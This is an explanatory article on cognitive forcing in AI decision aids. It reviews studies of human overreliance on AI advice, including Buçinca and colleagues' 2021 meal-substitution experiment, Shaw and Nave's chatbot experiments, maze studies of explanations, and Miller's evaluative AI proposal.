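# Cognitive forcing in AI-assisted decisions: less overreliance, more effort, lower user preference

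## What overreliance is and what cognitive forcing does about it

Cognitive forcing is a way to design AI decision aids, which are systems that recommend a diagnosis, a loan decision or an answer and leave the final choice to a person. The interface puts a step between the user and the AI's advice, such as a request for the user's own answer or a short wait. This step is meant to reduce overreliance, which is accepting wrong AI advice, by making the user think about the case before accepting the advice. The idea comes from emergency medicine.

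Someone looks at a photograph of a meal, say chicken, broccoli and rice, and has to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. On her own, she would pick the rice. But an AI system has missed the rice in the photograph, so it recommends replacing the broccoli and lists four substitutes, each with an estimate of the carbohydrates saved. The figures look precise, and she accepts the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave people online decisions of this kind. They designed the AI to miss the main source of carbohydrates on some plates and suggest replacing the next-highest source, which was already low in carbohydrates.

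### Counting overreliance

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong suggestions that people follow. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, measured as the share of correct suggestions that people reject. Appropriate reliance means following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

The two shares have different denominators. The table shows 100 invented yes-or-no decisions, made with an AI that is right in 80 of them.

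| | Advice shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases): person follows | 76 | 72 |
| AI right: person rejects | 4 | 8 |
| AI wrong (20 cases): person follows | 12 | 8 |
| AI wrong: person rejects | 8 | 12 |
| Overreliance | 12/20 = 60% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Underreliance | 4/80 = 5% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Appropriate reliance | (76 + 8)/100 = 84% | (72 + 12)/100 = 84% |
| Correct final decisions | 84 | 84 |

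Overreliance falls by a third and accuracy does not move, because the extra caution also costs four good suggestions. For yes-or-no decisions the relation is exact. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, *O* overreliance and *U* underreliance, then

accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*).

When the AI is right 80% of the time (*p* = 0.80), a rise of one percentage point in underreliance cancels out a fall of four points in overreliance. At 95%, it cancels out a fall of nineteen points. So the more accurate the AI is, the less a forcing step can increase people's general suspicion of it before their decisions get worse overall.

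When there are more than two options, accuracy can also fail to improve because a person who rejects a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong option. The meal task offered about ten ingredients to remove, and Buçinca and colleagues counted these cases separately, as human error.

The usual measure also counts mistakes the AI didn't cause. Suppose the person in the left-hand column had noted her own answer before seeing each suggestion, and was right at first on 12 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong. She kept 8 of those answers and gave up 4. On the other 8 cases, she had already made the AI's mistake herself. All 12 wrong final answers count as overreliance, but she would have done better alone on only 4 of them, as with the plate of rice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI systems that explain their advice, describes this overlap between a person's own mistakes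 and the AI's as the drawback of the usual percentages.

As a remedy, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right. If she was wrong at first on 30 of the 80 cases where the AI was right, and corrected 26 of them, her relative AI reliance is 87%.

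Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the plain percentages, ten used the newer ratios, and two graded the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Thirteen measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. If a study reports overreliance without underreliance or accuracy, readers can't tell whether users judged the AI's advice better or only became warier of it.

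The newer ratios can only be calculated if the person gives a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments in their review collected one before showing the AI's advice. Asking for a first answer is also one of the main forcing designs, so much of what researchers know about reliance comes from people who were already under a mild form of cognitive forcing.

### A recent measurement: "cognitive surrender"

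Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or deliberation. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work, as with a calculator, but keeps reasoning. Their paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, using seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10p, but it actually costs 5p.

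Each problem appeared next to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which people could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions, chosen at random, made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale in either case.

In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those who had it opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The chatbot also raised people's confidence, which averaged 77% in the group with it and 65% in the group without it. Confidence did not fall reliably among people who happened to get more problems on which the chatbot was set to be wrong.

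The 80% figure may overstate the harm. People chose when to consult the chatbot, perhaps mostly when they had no answer of their own, and the wrong answers were ones that many people give unaided. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 correct answers in every 100, is a sounder estimate, though that average includes the many problems on which nobody opened the chat. "Surrender" is also an inference, because somebody who read the rationale, thought it over and found it convincing would be counted the same as somebody who copied the number.

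Money and feedback together reduced this overreliance but did not eliminate it. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each correct answer, plus a lottery ticket, and told them after each problem whether they had been right. Rejection of wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, so people still adopted more than half of the wrong answers they saw. They also followed right advice more often, 92.2% of the time instead of 87.6%, which means they got better at telling good advice from bad, unlike in the right-hand column of the invented table. However, instant feedback is possible only when someone already knows the answer. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy without reliably changing how well people told good advice from bad.

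### From the emergency department to the interface

Doctors faced a version of this problem without AI. A physician who decides too early that a headache is benign may miss a brain haemorrhage despite knowing enough to diagnose it. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the emergency physician Pat Croskerry traced most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to errors of thinking, and proposed that clinicians learn to interrupt such errors by monitoring their own reasoning. He described strategies at three levels (universal, generic and specific), with the specific ones aimed at known pitfalls.

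Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, placed these strategies on a wider scale of "forcing functions", which runs from nudges at the soft end to physical constraints at the hard end. For example, a hospital that removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards uses a physical constraint to make one fatal mistake impossible. Cognitive forcing is in between, because the clinician can still make the mistake but has to consider an alternative first.

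Checklists are the most familiar form of cognitive forcing. The TWED checklist for diagnosis, described in *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, prompts the doctor to consider the threat to the patient, what else the illness could be, the evidence, and any "dispositional factors" that may be affecting the doctor's judgement. A diagnostic time-out is a deliberate pause to look for shortcuts in one's own reasoning. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes one way to use the pause, which is to imagine a future in which the current diagnosis has turned out wrong. Other rules require the doctor to rule out the worst case or to look for evidence for the opposite conclusion. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed results in medical training.

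The medical practice most similar to the AI designs is one that Croskerry and colleagues list under another heading, "exposure control". Some emergency physicians do not read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves, and clinicians can ask colleagues to hold back a diagnosis until they have formed their own impression. Croskerry and colleagues knew of no published example of exposure control.

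Buçinca and colleagues took from this literature a distinction between education, which prepares people for future decisions, and forcing, which acts at the moment of decision. A clinician using Croskerry's approach has to remember the strategy and choose to apply it, whereas a software interface can withhold the advice.

### Three designs, as a user meets them

In the ordinary design, which Buçinca and colleagues call simple explainable AI, the user sees the photograph of the meal, the AI's suggestion and its explanation all at once, then chooses. Each forcing design changes when the advice appears, or whether it appears at all.

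In the judgement-first design (called "update" in the 2021 experiment), the user first sees only the photograph and two menus, one for the ingredient to remove and one for its replacement. Suppose she chooses rice and a substitute. The AI's suggestion and explanation then appear, and she may revise her choice. If the AI suggests broccoli instead, she has a disagreement to resolve, and the designers hoped she would be curious enough to read the explanation for its content.

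The delay design ("wait") shows the photograph with a message that the AI is processing the image, then shows the suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds. The message was false, because the simulated AI drew its answers from a prepared table. The delay was meant to give the user time to form a hypothesis and then check the explanation against it, but the design doesn't require her to do either.

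In the on-demand design, users see the AI's advice only if they click a button marked "See AI's suggestion". They can click at once, after thinking, or never. Buçinca and colleagues regarded this as a light form of forcing, on the theory that people attend more closely to an explanation they have asked for. They also worried that unrequested advice contradicting a person's first idea could provoke resistance and lead to underreliance. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was also on demand, and people who opened it still adopted most of its wrong answers. But no group in their experiments saw the advice without asking for it, so the results cannot show whether the extra click helped.

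The designs differ a good deal in what they require of users. The judgement-first design requires an answer, though it may be careless. The delay design requires only that users wait, and the on-demand design requires only a click.

### Measuring the person and the experience

All of these designs depend on the user's willingness to think, so researchers often measure need for cognition, a stable trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published a questionnaire for it in 1982. Respondents rate how well statements describe them, such as that they prefer complex problems to simple ones, or that thinking is not their idea of fun. Agreeing with the second statement lowers the score. Buçinca and colleagues used four items from the scale, and Shaw and Nave used a five-item short form.

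The need for cognition score reflects how much people enjoy thinking more than how well they reason. Shaw and Nave also gave participants a timed reasoning test, and in the first experiment the correlations among all the personality, trust and ability measures were small, between −0.19 and 0.19. Across the three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher in need for cognition had roughly half the odds of adopting a wrong answer from the chatbot rather than overriding it and answering correctly.

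The evidence on effort, trust and preference comes almost entirely from self-report. Many studies of mental effort use the NASA Task Load Index, on which people separately rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Buçinca and colleagues instead asked people to rate their agreement with single statements on a five-point scale. They measured effort with "I found this task difficult" and "The system was complex", although the first concerns the task as much as the interface. They measured trust with "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement". Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have to rely on a system she does not much trust.

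The measure of preference was the statement "I would like to use this system frequently". Each participant used two designs and rated each one after finishing with it, but did not have to choose between them.

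## Theory: why forcing should work, and why it may be the wrong remedy

Whether a forcing step is a sensible remedy depends on why people accept wrong advice. If they accept it out of habit, an interruption should help. If they have decided that checking is not worth the effort, an interruption mostly adds more effort, and making the advice easier to check would help more.

### Habit: the dual-process account

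Buçinca and colleagues start from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. People mostly use System 1, and it usually works well, but its shortcuts lead to predictable errors.

Designers who add explanations to an AI's advice assume that users will read each one and notice faulty reasoning. Most users don't, because careful reading takes System 2 effort. Instead, they form a general opinion of how good the AI is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. An explanation then makes the AI look competent, whatever reasons it contains. In the meal task, the carbohydrate figures could reassure a user even when the AI had missed the rice on the plate. This would explain why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments, and apparently increased it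 in some.

If that is right, better explanations can't help a person who doesn't read them. A forcing step interrupts the rule of thumb at the moment of decision, so the user starts to think about this particular plate, and the content of the explanation can then affect the decision. This last step is the least certain, because a user who stops to think may still not find the mistake.

### Anchoring and reactance

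Two narrower ideas support particular designs. One is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one learns first and to adjust too little afterwards. A user who first sees a suggestion to replace the broccoli starts her own reasoning from that suggestion. The judgement-first design lets her settle on an answer before the advice can influence it, and Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the advice after deciding alone. However, a first answer can become an anchor too. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which experts who judged first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

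Anchoring also gives some support to the delay design, since a user may form a view while she waits. The main argument for a delay, though, is that earlier research found people judged more accurately when an algorithm was slow.

The on-demand design is meant to avoid reactance, the resistance that unrequested advice can provoke. Reactance makes people reject good advice, so avoiding it should reduce underreliance, but this gives no reason to expect less overreliance. To reduce overreliance, the design depends on people reading what they asked for.

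### Choice: the cost-benefit account

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, even if people are barely aware of making it. A user can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Each option takes some time and effort and has some chance of being right, and people choose the one that seems the best trade-off. On this view, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

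Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put a simple version of this into a formula. Suppose a correct decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer oneself costs effort λ. The AI is right with probability *P*(AI), and the person, working alone, with probability *P*(H). Accepting the advice is worth *P*(AI)γ − (1 − *P*(AI))β. Solving the case is worth the same expression with *P*(H) in place of *P*(AI), minus λ. Somebody who wants the highest expected payoff therefore accepts whenever

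*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ/(γ + β).

With γ = 4, β = 1 and λ = 1, the last term is 0.2. A person who would be right 85% of the time alone does better to accept advice from an AI that is right only 70% of the time, because accepting is worth 2.5 and solving is worth 2.25. She knows all the probabilities and has no misplaced trust in the AI, but the extra accuracy is not worth the effort of solving the problem herself.

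In a judgement-first design, the user incurs λ whether or not she then takes the advice. The last term of the formula therefore disappears, and she has no reason to prefer the less accurate answer, provided that her first answer was an honest attempt. A required wait or click makes accepting the advice slightly more burdensome, which offsets part of λ. So the cost-benefit account also predicts that forcing can reduce overreliance, but it differs on why, and on whether another remedy would work better.

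### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants recruited online had to pick the one that connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw an explanation, either a route drawn on the maze or written directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

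The first study (340 people) used easy, medium and hard mazes, with grids of 10×10, 25×25 and 50×50 squares. When people saw only the suggestion, they overrelied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The drawn route made no clear difference in easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in medium ones, where they had expected it to help. It did reduce overreliance in hard mazes, with an estimated effect of 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this is a difference in log odds, as it appears to be, people without the route had nearly six times the odds of following a wrong suggestion.

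The second study added 170 people who got the written directions. They overrelied more than people who saw the drawn route, on both medium and hard mazes. In an unplanned analysis, they overrelied no more or less than people who got the suggestion alone, at any level of difficulty. This result doesn't fit the dual-process account well. If people take an explanation as a sign of competence, directions that are tedious to check should have increased overreliance. But the researchers had tried to minimize the role of trust, for instance by giving the AI no name and not stating its accuracy, so people may have been less likely to take the directions as a sign of competence.

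The third study, which was exploratory, tested 31 more people and made the AI's mistakes more obvious on hard mazes. For 16 people, the drawn route stopped at the wall it should not have crossed. For the other 15, it continued past the wall in blue, and overreliance was 0%. That group is very small. A bigger problem is that a system can draw such a line only if it can detect where its own answer fails, in which case it could correct the answer instead.

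In the fourth study, 114 participants earned one cent for each correct hard maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the pay was higher (estimate 0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46), and the drawn route still helped.

In the fifth study (76 people), the researchers tried to measure how much people value an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each choice. The amount a person would finally give up is the value they put on the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. These sums are tiny, since 100 credits on a medium maze were worth ten cents.

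### How far the mazes carry

The results mostly fit the account, but mazes suit it unusually well. A drawn route lets the user verify the answer completely, whereas a highlighted patch on a medical scan shows which area influenced the diagnosis but not whether the diagnosis is right. Vasconcelos has acknowledged that developers have few kinds of explanation that are much quicker to check than the task is to do, and said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that "maybe we need to build some."

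Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had preregistered two studies that used questions about Wikipedia articles, with one paragraph to read in the easy version and five in the hard one. They saw no sign of a large effect, stopped early and reported no figures. They attribute this to five paragraphs being easy to skim, and many participants did describe skimming or searching. They may well be right, but one could reconcile the account with almost any null result by deciding afterwards that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard. A stricter test would measure how much effort checking takes, separately and in advance.

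They also give two different reasons why the 2021 forcing designs may have worked. In one passage they suggest that the designs made the task harder, and in another that the designs made relying on the AI harder. The first is hard to reconcile with their own finding that harder mazes increased overreliance when people had no explanation to help them. The second is consistent with the formula. They could not test either, because none of their studies included a forcing condition.

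People may also misjudge the time and effort involved. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Collins, Jurafsky and Hawkins, 2026) reports three preregistered studies of simple tasks with 2,691 people. Participants often chose to use AI when it saved them no meaningful time or effort. They overestimated the savings and underestimated how often they had used it. People who had used AI earlier in the session were also more likely to use it again, which looks at least as much like habit as calculation. If people misjudge effort in this way, making checks easier may not be enough, because they would also have to notice that checking had become easier.

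### Miller's objection: the machine still goes first

The user still ends up judging the machine's answer, whether the advice arrives late or comes with a better explanation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks this is the underlying mistake. He imagines two advisers: Bluster, who announces the right answer and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Cognitive forcing, he argues, only delays Bluster's answer, and the explanation still covers only the AI's choice. A user who had decided to replace the rice learns why the AI would replace the broccoli, but gets no help in testing her own idea.

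His alternative is hypothesis-driven decision support, which he also calls "evaluative AI". In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system narrows these to three without ranking them. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, it lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and recent colour change). She can then do the same for the other two, and the system never recommends one.

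Miller bases this on research showing that experts tend to use intuition to reach a few likely options, then look for evidence about each. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, the best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on an early idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Miller is therefore wary of blaming intuition (System 1), since a design that overrides it may discard expertise. He cites diagnoses in gastroenterology where intuition clearly outperformed step-by-step reasoning. He also accepts that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce effort. He intends it for decisions that are infrequent and important enough to justify the time.

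Tests so far have had mixed results. Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it, while another saw the evidence on all three options but no recommendation. Overreliance was 73.9% in the first group and 53.3% in the second, where it was counted as agreement with the AI's hidden answer. Underreliance was higher in the second group, at 24.4% compared with 17.8%, and both groups took about the same time.

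That exchange seems good in this study, where the researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them. If the AI were right more than about 76% of the time, and the shifts were the same size, the added rejections would include more correct suggestions than wrong ones. People might behave differently with a better AI.

Users can also infer a hidden recommendation from the evidence. Le and colleagues scored each feature of a house by its weight of evidence, log[*P*(feature | option)/*P*(feature | other options)], so that positive values support an option and negative values count against it. When all the options are initially equally likely, the model's prediction is the option with the highest total, so a user who adds up the evidence fairly arrives at the hidden recommendation. In a smaller follow-up, the evidence on one house supported the wrong price band, and everyone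 who relied on this design chose that band.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. He asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates by squared error, where lower is better and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. People who could call up evidence for and against averaged 0.230, compared with 0.200 for those with no help and 0.173 for those with only a recommendation. The differences were not statistically significant. Of the 91 people who could open the evidence, only 57 did so in every round. Kornowicz suggests that some may have decided it was not worth their time, which fits the cost-benefit account.

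The claim that recommendations change how people judge has better support. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before they answered yes. Tools for exploring alternatives did not remove this shift when the recommendation was still shown. People who had the tools but no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people with a plain recommendation. It is less clear whether the shift is a bias, because people working alone were very reluctant to say yes (their threshold was 1.16, where zero is neutral) and the recommendations moved people closer to neutral.

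### Hullman's question: what does a forcing result tell anyone?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use data, raised a different doubt in a 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. She described feeling a little disappointed whenever researchers report that making people stop and think improves their decisions. If an interruption is enough, the researchers were wrong to assume that people had been deciding deliberately, and the result mostly shows that people had not been paying attention. Such a result is little help in harder cases, in which people think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs. This matters for experiments with online workers, who are paid by the task and have good reason to hurry. A doctor studying a difficult scan may already be paying much closer attention.

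A follow-up comment under Hullman's post, apparently also hers, proposes using such results as a baseline. The effect of a bare interruption estimates how much can be gained from attention alone, and a more sophisticated intervention should have to beat it. The written directions in the maze studies come fairly close to such a comparison. They also showed the user something extra but did not help, so it is less likely that the drawn route worked just by attracting attention.

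Buçinca and colleagues argue that forcing gets people to engage with explanations, but their 2021 experiment lacked the corresponding comparison because all three forcing designs included an explanation. A condition with forcing and a bare suggestion would have shown whether the explanations contributed anything or people simply thought about the plate.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

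Both accounts assume that people dislike mental effort, but they differ on how task difficulty changes the effect of explanations. On the dual-process account, users treat an explanation as a sign of competence, so it should not reduce overreliance without a forcing step, however hard the task is. On the cost-benefit account, an explanation should reduce overreliance by itself when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and a forcing step would then add little. The hard-maze results support the cost-benefit prediction that explanations can reduce overreliance without forcing, but they don't show whether forcing would add much. A defender of the dual-process account could reply that a line turning blue at a wall is visible at a glance, so System 1 can catch the mistake unaided. To separate the accounts, researchers would need to combine forcing with both easy and difficult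 explanations in the same experiment.

If overreliance is a habit, incentives should matter less, because people do not respond to incentives they never stop to consider. But participants in the maze study did respond to 50 cents. Pay and feedback together also reduced overreliance in Shaw and Nave's experiment, though most of it remained. Deliberate choice therefore seems to explain part of overreliance but leaves much of it unexplained.

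Holstein and colleagues also showed that paying people to solve problems themselves can fail to improve accuracy. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 for solving the image themselves instead of accepting the AI's suggestion. The second group accepted 13.0% of suggestions outright, against 50.5% in the first, but their accuracy was 63.2%, against 64.3%. Many chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer anyway, and some admitted doing so for the bonus. A third group could earn a bonus only where the AI was unsure, and their accuracy was 65.3%. On images that people tend to judge better than the AI, this group got 57.3% right, against 49.9% in the first group. But they also accepted less advice on images where the AI was the better judge.

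The accounts also differ on who should benefit. Forcing should most help people who enjoy thinking, since others can get past it without much thought. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing did help people with a high need for cognition more, on average. Making checking easier should most help people who find effort unpleasant, because effort was what put them off. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no such pattern in their planned analysis of the hard mazes. In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, the drawn route made less difference to people with a higher need for cognition. This fits the cost-benefit account, but it comes from the weaker of the two analyses.

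## The 2021 experiment behind the claim

The 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is the usual source for three claims: that forcing reduces how much wrong advice people accept, that people do best with the designs they like least, and that people who enjoy thinking get most of the benefit. The experiment gives good evidence that forcing helped people notice when the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, but much weaker evidence for the other two claims.

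### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A session took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions about meals, with a different, randomly chosen design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice. In the other twelve, the simulated AI was right nine times and wrong three.

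The experiment had nine designs, and the paper covers six of them: no AI, two versions of simple explainable AI, and the judgement-first, delay and on-demand designs. One of the simple explainable AI versions also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure.

People chose an ingredient to remove and a substitute for it, each from a list of about ten. The ingredient was right if it was the main source of carbohydrates. The full decision was right only if the ingredient was right and the substitute scored best on the researchers' formula. The formula took the harmonic mean of the percentage of carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour, an average that is low if either figure is low. The researchers calculated flavour similarity as the number of flavour molecules two foods share divided by the number found in either. Random guessing would get the ingredient right about 10%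 of the time and the full decision right about 1% of the time.

Few people could work out the best substitute unaided, so the full decision partly measures whether they had a useful ranking. They didn't have one when the AI was wrong, because it ranked substitutes for the broccoli, and a user who correctly removed the rice had to choose a replacement without help.

Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 people who, on more than 55% of the questions, had chosen to remove something that wasn't on the plate. They dropped another 12 who had used only the exploratory designs that the paper leaves out, and analysed the remaining 199.

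The exclusion rule was sensible, but it may have affected some designs more than others. The AI only suggested removing things that were on the plate, so a careless person who copied its suggestions for one whole block could pick something not on the plate in at most half of her choices, and would stay in the sample. A careless person who had no AI, or never clicked to see its advice, was more likely to be excluded. This could have left more careless people among the users of simple explainable AI and made forcing look better than it was. The paper doesn't break down exclusions by design, so the size of any bias is unknown.

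### What people did when the AI was wrong

The table gives average results for each type of design. The researchers used a statistical model that accounts for some people contributing two blocks.

| | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: right full decision | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| AI wrong: right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
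| AI wrong: followed the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: right full decision | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI's full suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |

When the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates, 8% of choices were right with simple explainable AI, compared with 27% with forcing. Overreliance, meaning choosing the wrong ingredient the AI suggested, fell from 64% to 48% (p = .003, d = .36, between a small and a medium effect). The share of choices that were wrong in other ways hardly changed. People who stopped following the AI therefore seem mostly to have found the right ingredient, so forcing did more than make them suspicious of the AI.

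Even so, forcing undid less than half of the damage from wrong advice. On the same questions, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Wrong advice with an explanation lowered that by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of them. The meals were affected similarly. On these questions, people's substitutions cut carbohydrates by an average of 24% with no AI, 11% with forcing and 3% with simple explainable AI.

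In the judgement-first design, people answered alone before seeing the AI's advice. About half of their first answers should have been right, as they were for people with no AI. If their final accuracy was close to the forcing average of 27%, many of them gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues combined the three forcing designs in their tables and did not report first answers, so readers can't calculate how often this happened.

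The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, nor did the two versions of simple explainable AI. This is weak evidence that the designs work equally well. The analysis of wrong advice covers 663 decisions, or 221 blocks with three wrong suggestions each. That is about 44 blocks per design, enough to reveal only large differences. A developer therefore can't use the experiment to choose among the forcing designs. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a confidence warning helps, although the version with one did not do significantly better.

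On the full decision, the share of right answers rose from 3% to 9%, a statistically significant increase. Overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant (d = .12). The significant reduction in overreliance that Buçinca and colleagues attribute to forcing in their abstract was in the choice of ingredient.

That measure is preferable because people apparently counted as following the AI's full suggestion only if they chose the first of the four substitutes it listed. Someone who removed the broccoli as advised but chose the third substitute would count as having made her own mistake, even though she had relied on the AI. This would explain why measured overreliance was so much lower for the full decision, and it may have hidden part of the effect of forcing.

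One of the supporting analyses is less reliable. The researchers compared the overall mix of right answers, overreliance and other errors using a test that treated all 663 decisions as independent, although each person had made at least three of them. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn that treating repeated measurements of the same person this way makes results look more certain than they are. The fall from 64% to 48% is not affected, because it comes from a separate model that allowed for differences between people.

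### Why overall accuracy did not improve

Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would improve decisions across all the questions, but reported that it did not. People chose the right ingredient 56% of the time with simple explainable AI and 57% with forcing. For full decisions, the figures were 35% and 33%.

The AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the overall figure by almost five points, but it rose by one. This implies that people with forcing did about five points worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%). Whether forcing helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong.

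Both groups with AI did better overall than people without it, who chose the right ingredient 42% of the time. But both did much worse than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

### What people thought of the designs

The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 5, for the four statements about preference, trust and effort.

| Average rating | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Forcing |
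|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

User ratings of the forcing and simple explainable AI designs differed significantly only on complexity. People liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less on average, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The difference in trust came closest to significance (p ≈ .09), so a small real drop is plausible. Ratings of difficulty were almost identical.

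On average, people also leaned towards wanting to use the forcing designs frequently, rating them 3.62, where 3 is neutral. They liked the no-AI design least.

People gave the highest average complexity rating to the design with no AI, even though it had only a photograph and two menus and was surely the simplest interface in the experiment. They may have been rating how hard the task felt without help. If so, the higher rating for forcing might also partly reflect having to think about the meal.

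Most participants had no chance to compare forcing with simple explainable AI. Of the 33 pairs of designs possible in the final sample, only six included both. If every pair was equally likely, about 18% of participants used both. The others rated either forcing or the quicker simple explainable AI without having seen the other. A user who switched between them at work might feel more strongly about the difference.

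### Where the trade-off comes from

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to do better with designs they liked less. They cite research in which students learned more from demanding, active classes but preferred passive classes and believed they had learned more in the passive ones. They tested for a similar trade-off, predicting a negative correlation between how acceptable people found an interface and how well they did when the AI was wrong.

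People who gave lower ratings for preference and trust made more correct decisions on questions the AI got wrong, both on the ingredient and on the full decision. People who found the task more difficult were also better at finding the right ingredient on those questions. The paper concludes that people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least and found most difficult.

That conclusion is about designs, but the correlations are between ratings and scores, which also vary among people using the same design. Suppose two people use simple explainable AI. One notices three times that the AI has missed the obvious source of carbohydrates, and the other never notices. The first gets more answers right, but she probably rates the system as less trustworthy and is less keen to use it again. Enough pairs like this would produce a negative correlation between scores and ratings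 even if every design were equally popular.

People found forcing and simple explainable AI equally difficult on average, so the correlation with difficulty must come from differences among people using similar designs, from the group with no AI, or from both. People with no AI liked their design least, found the task hardest and did best on the questions where the AI was wrong, so "people did best in the condition they liked least" accurately describes working without AI.

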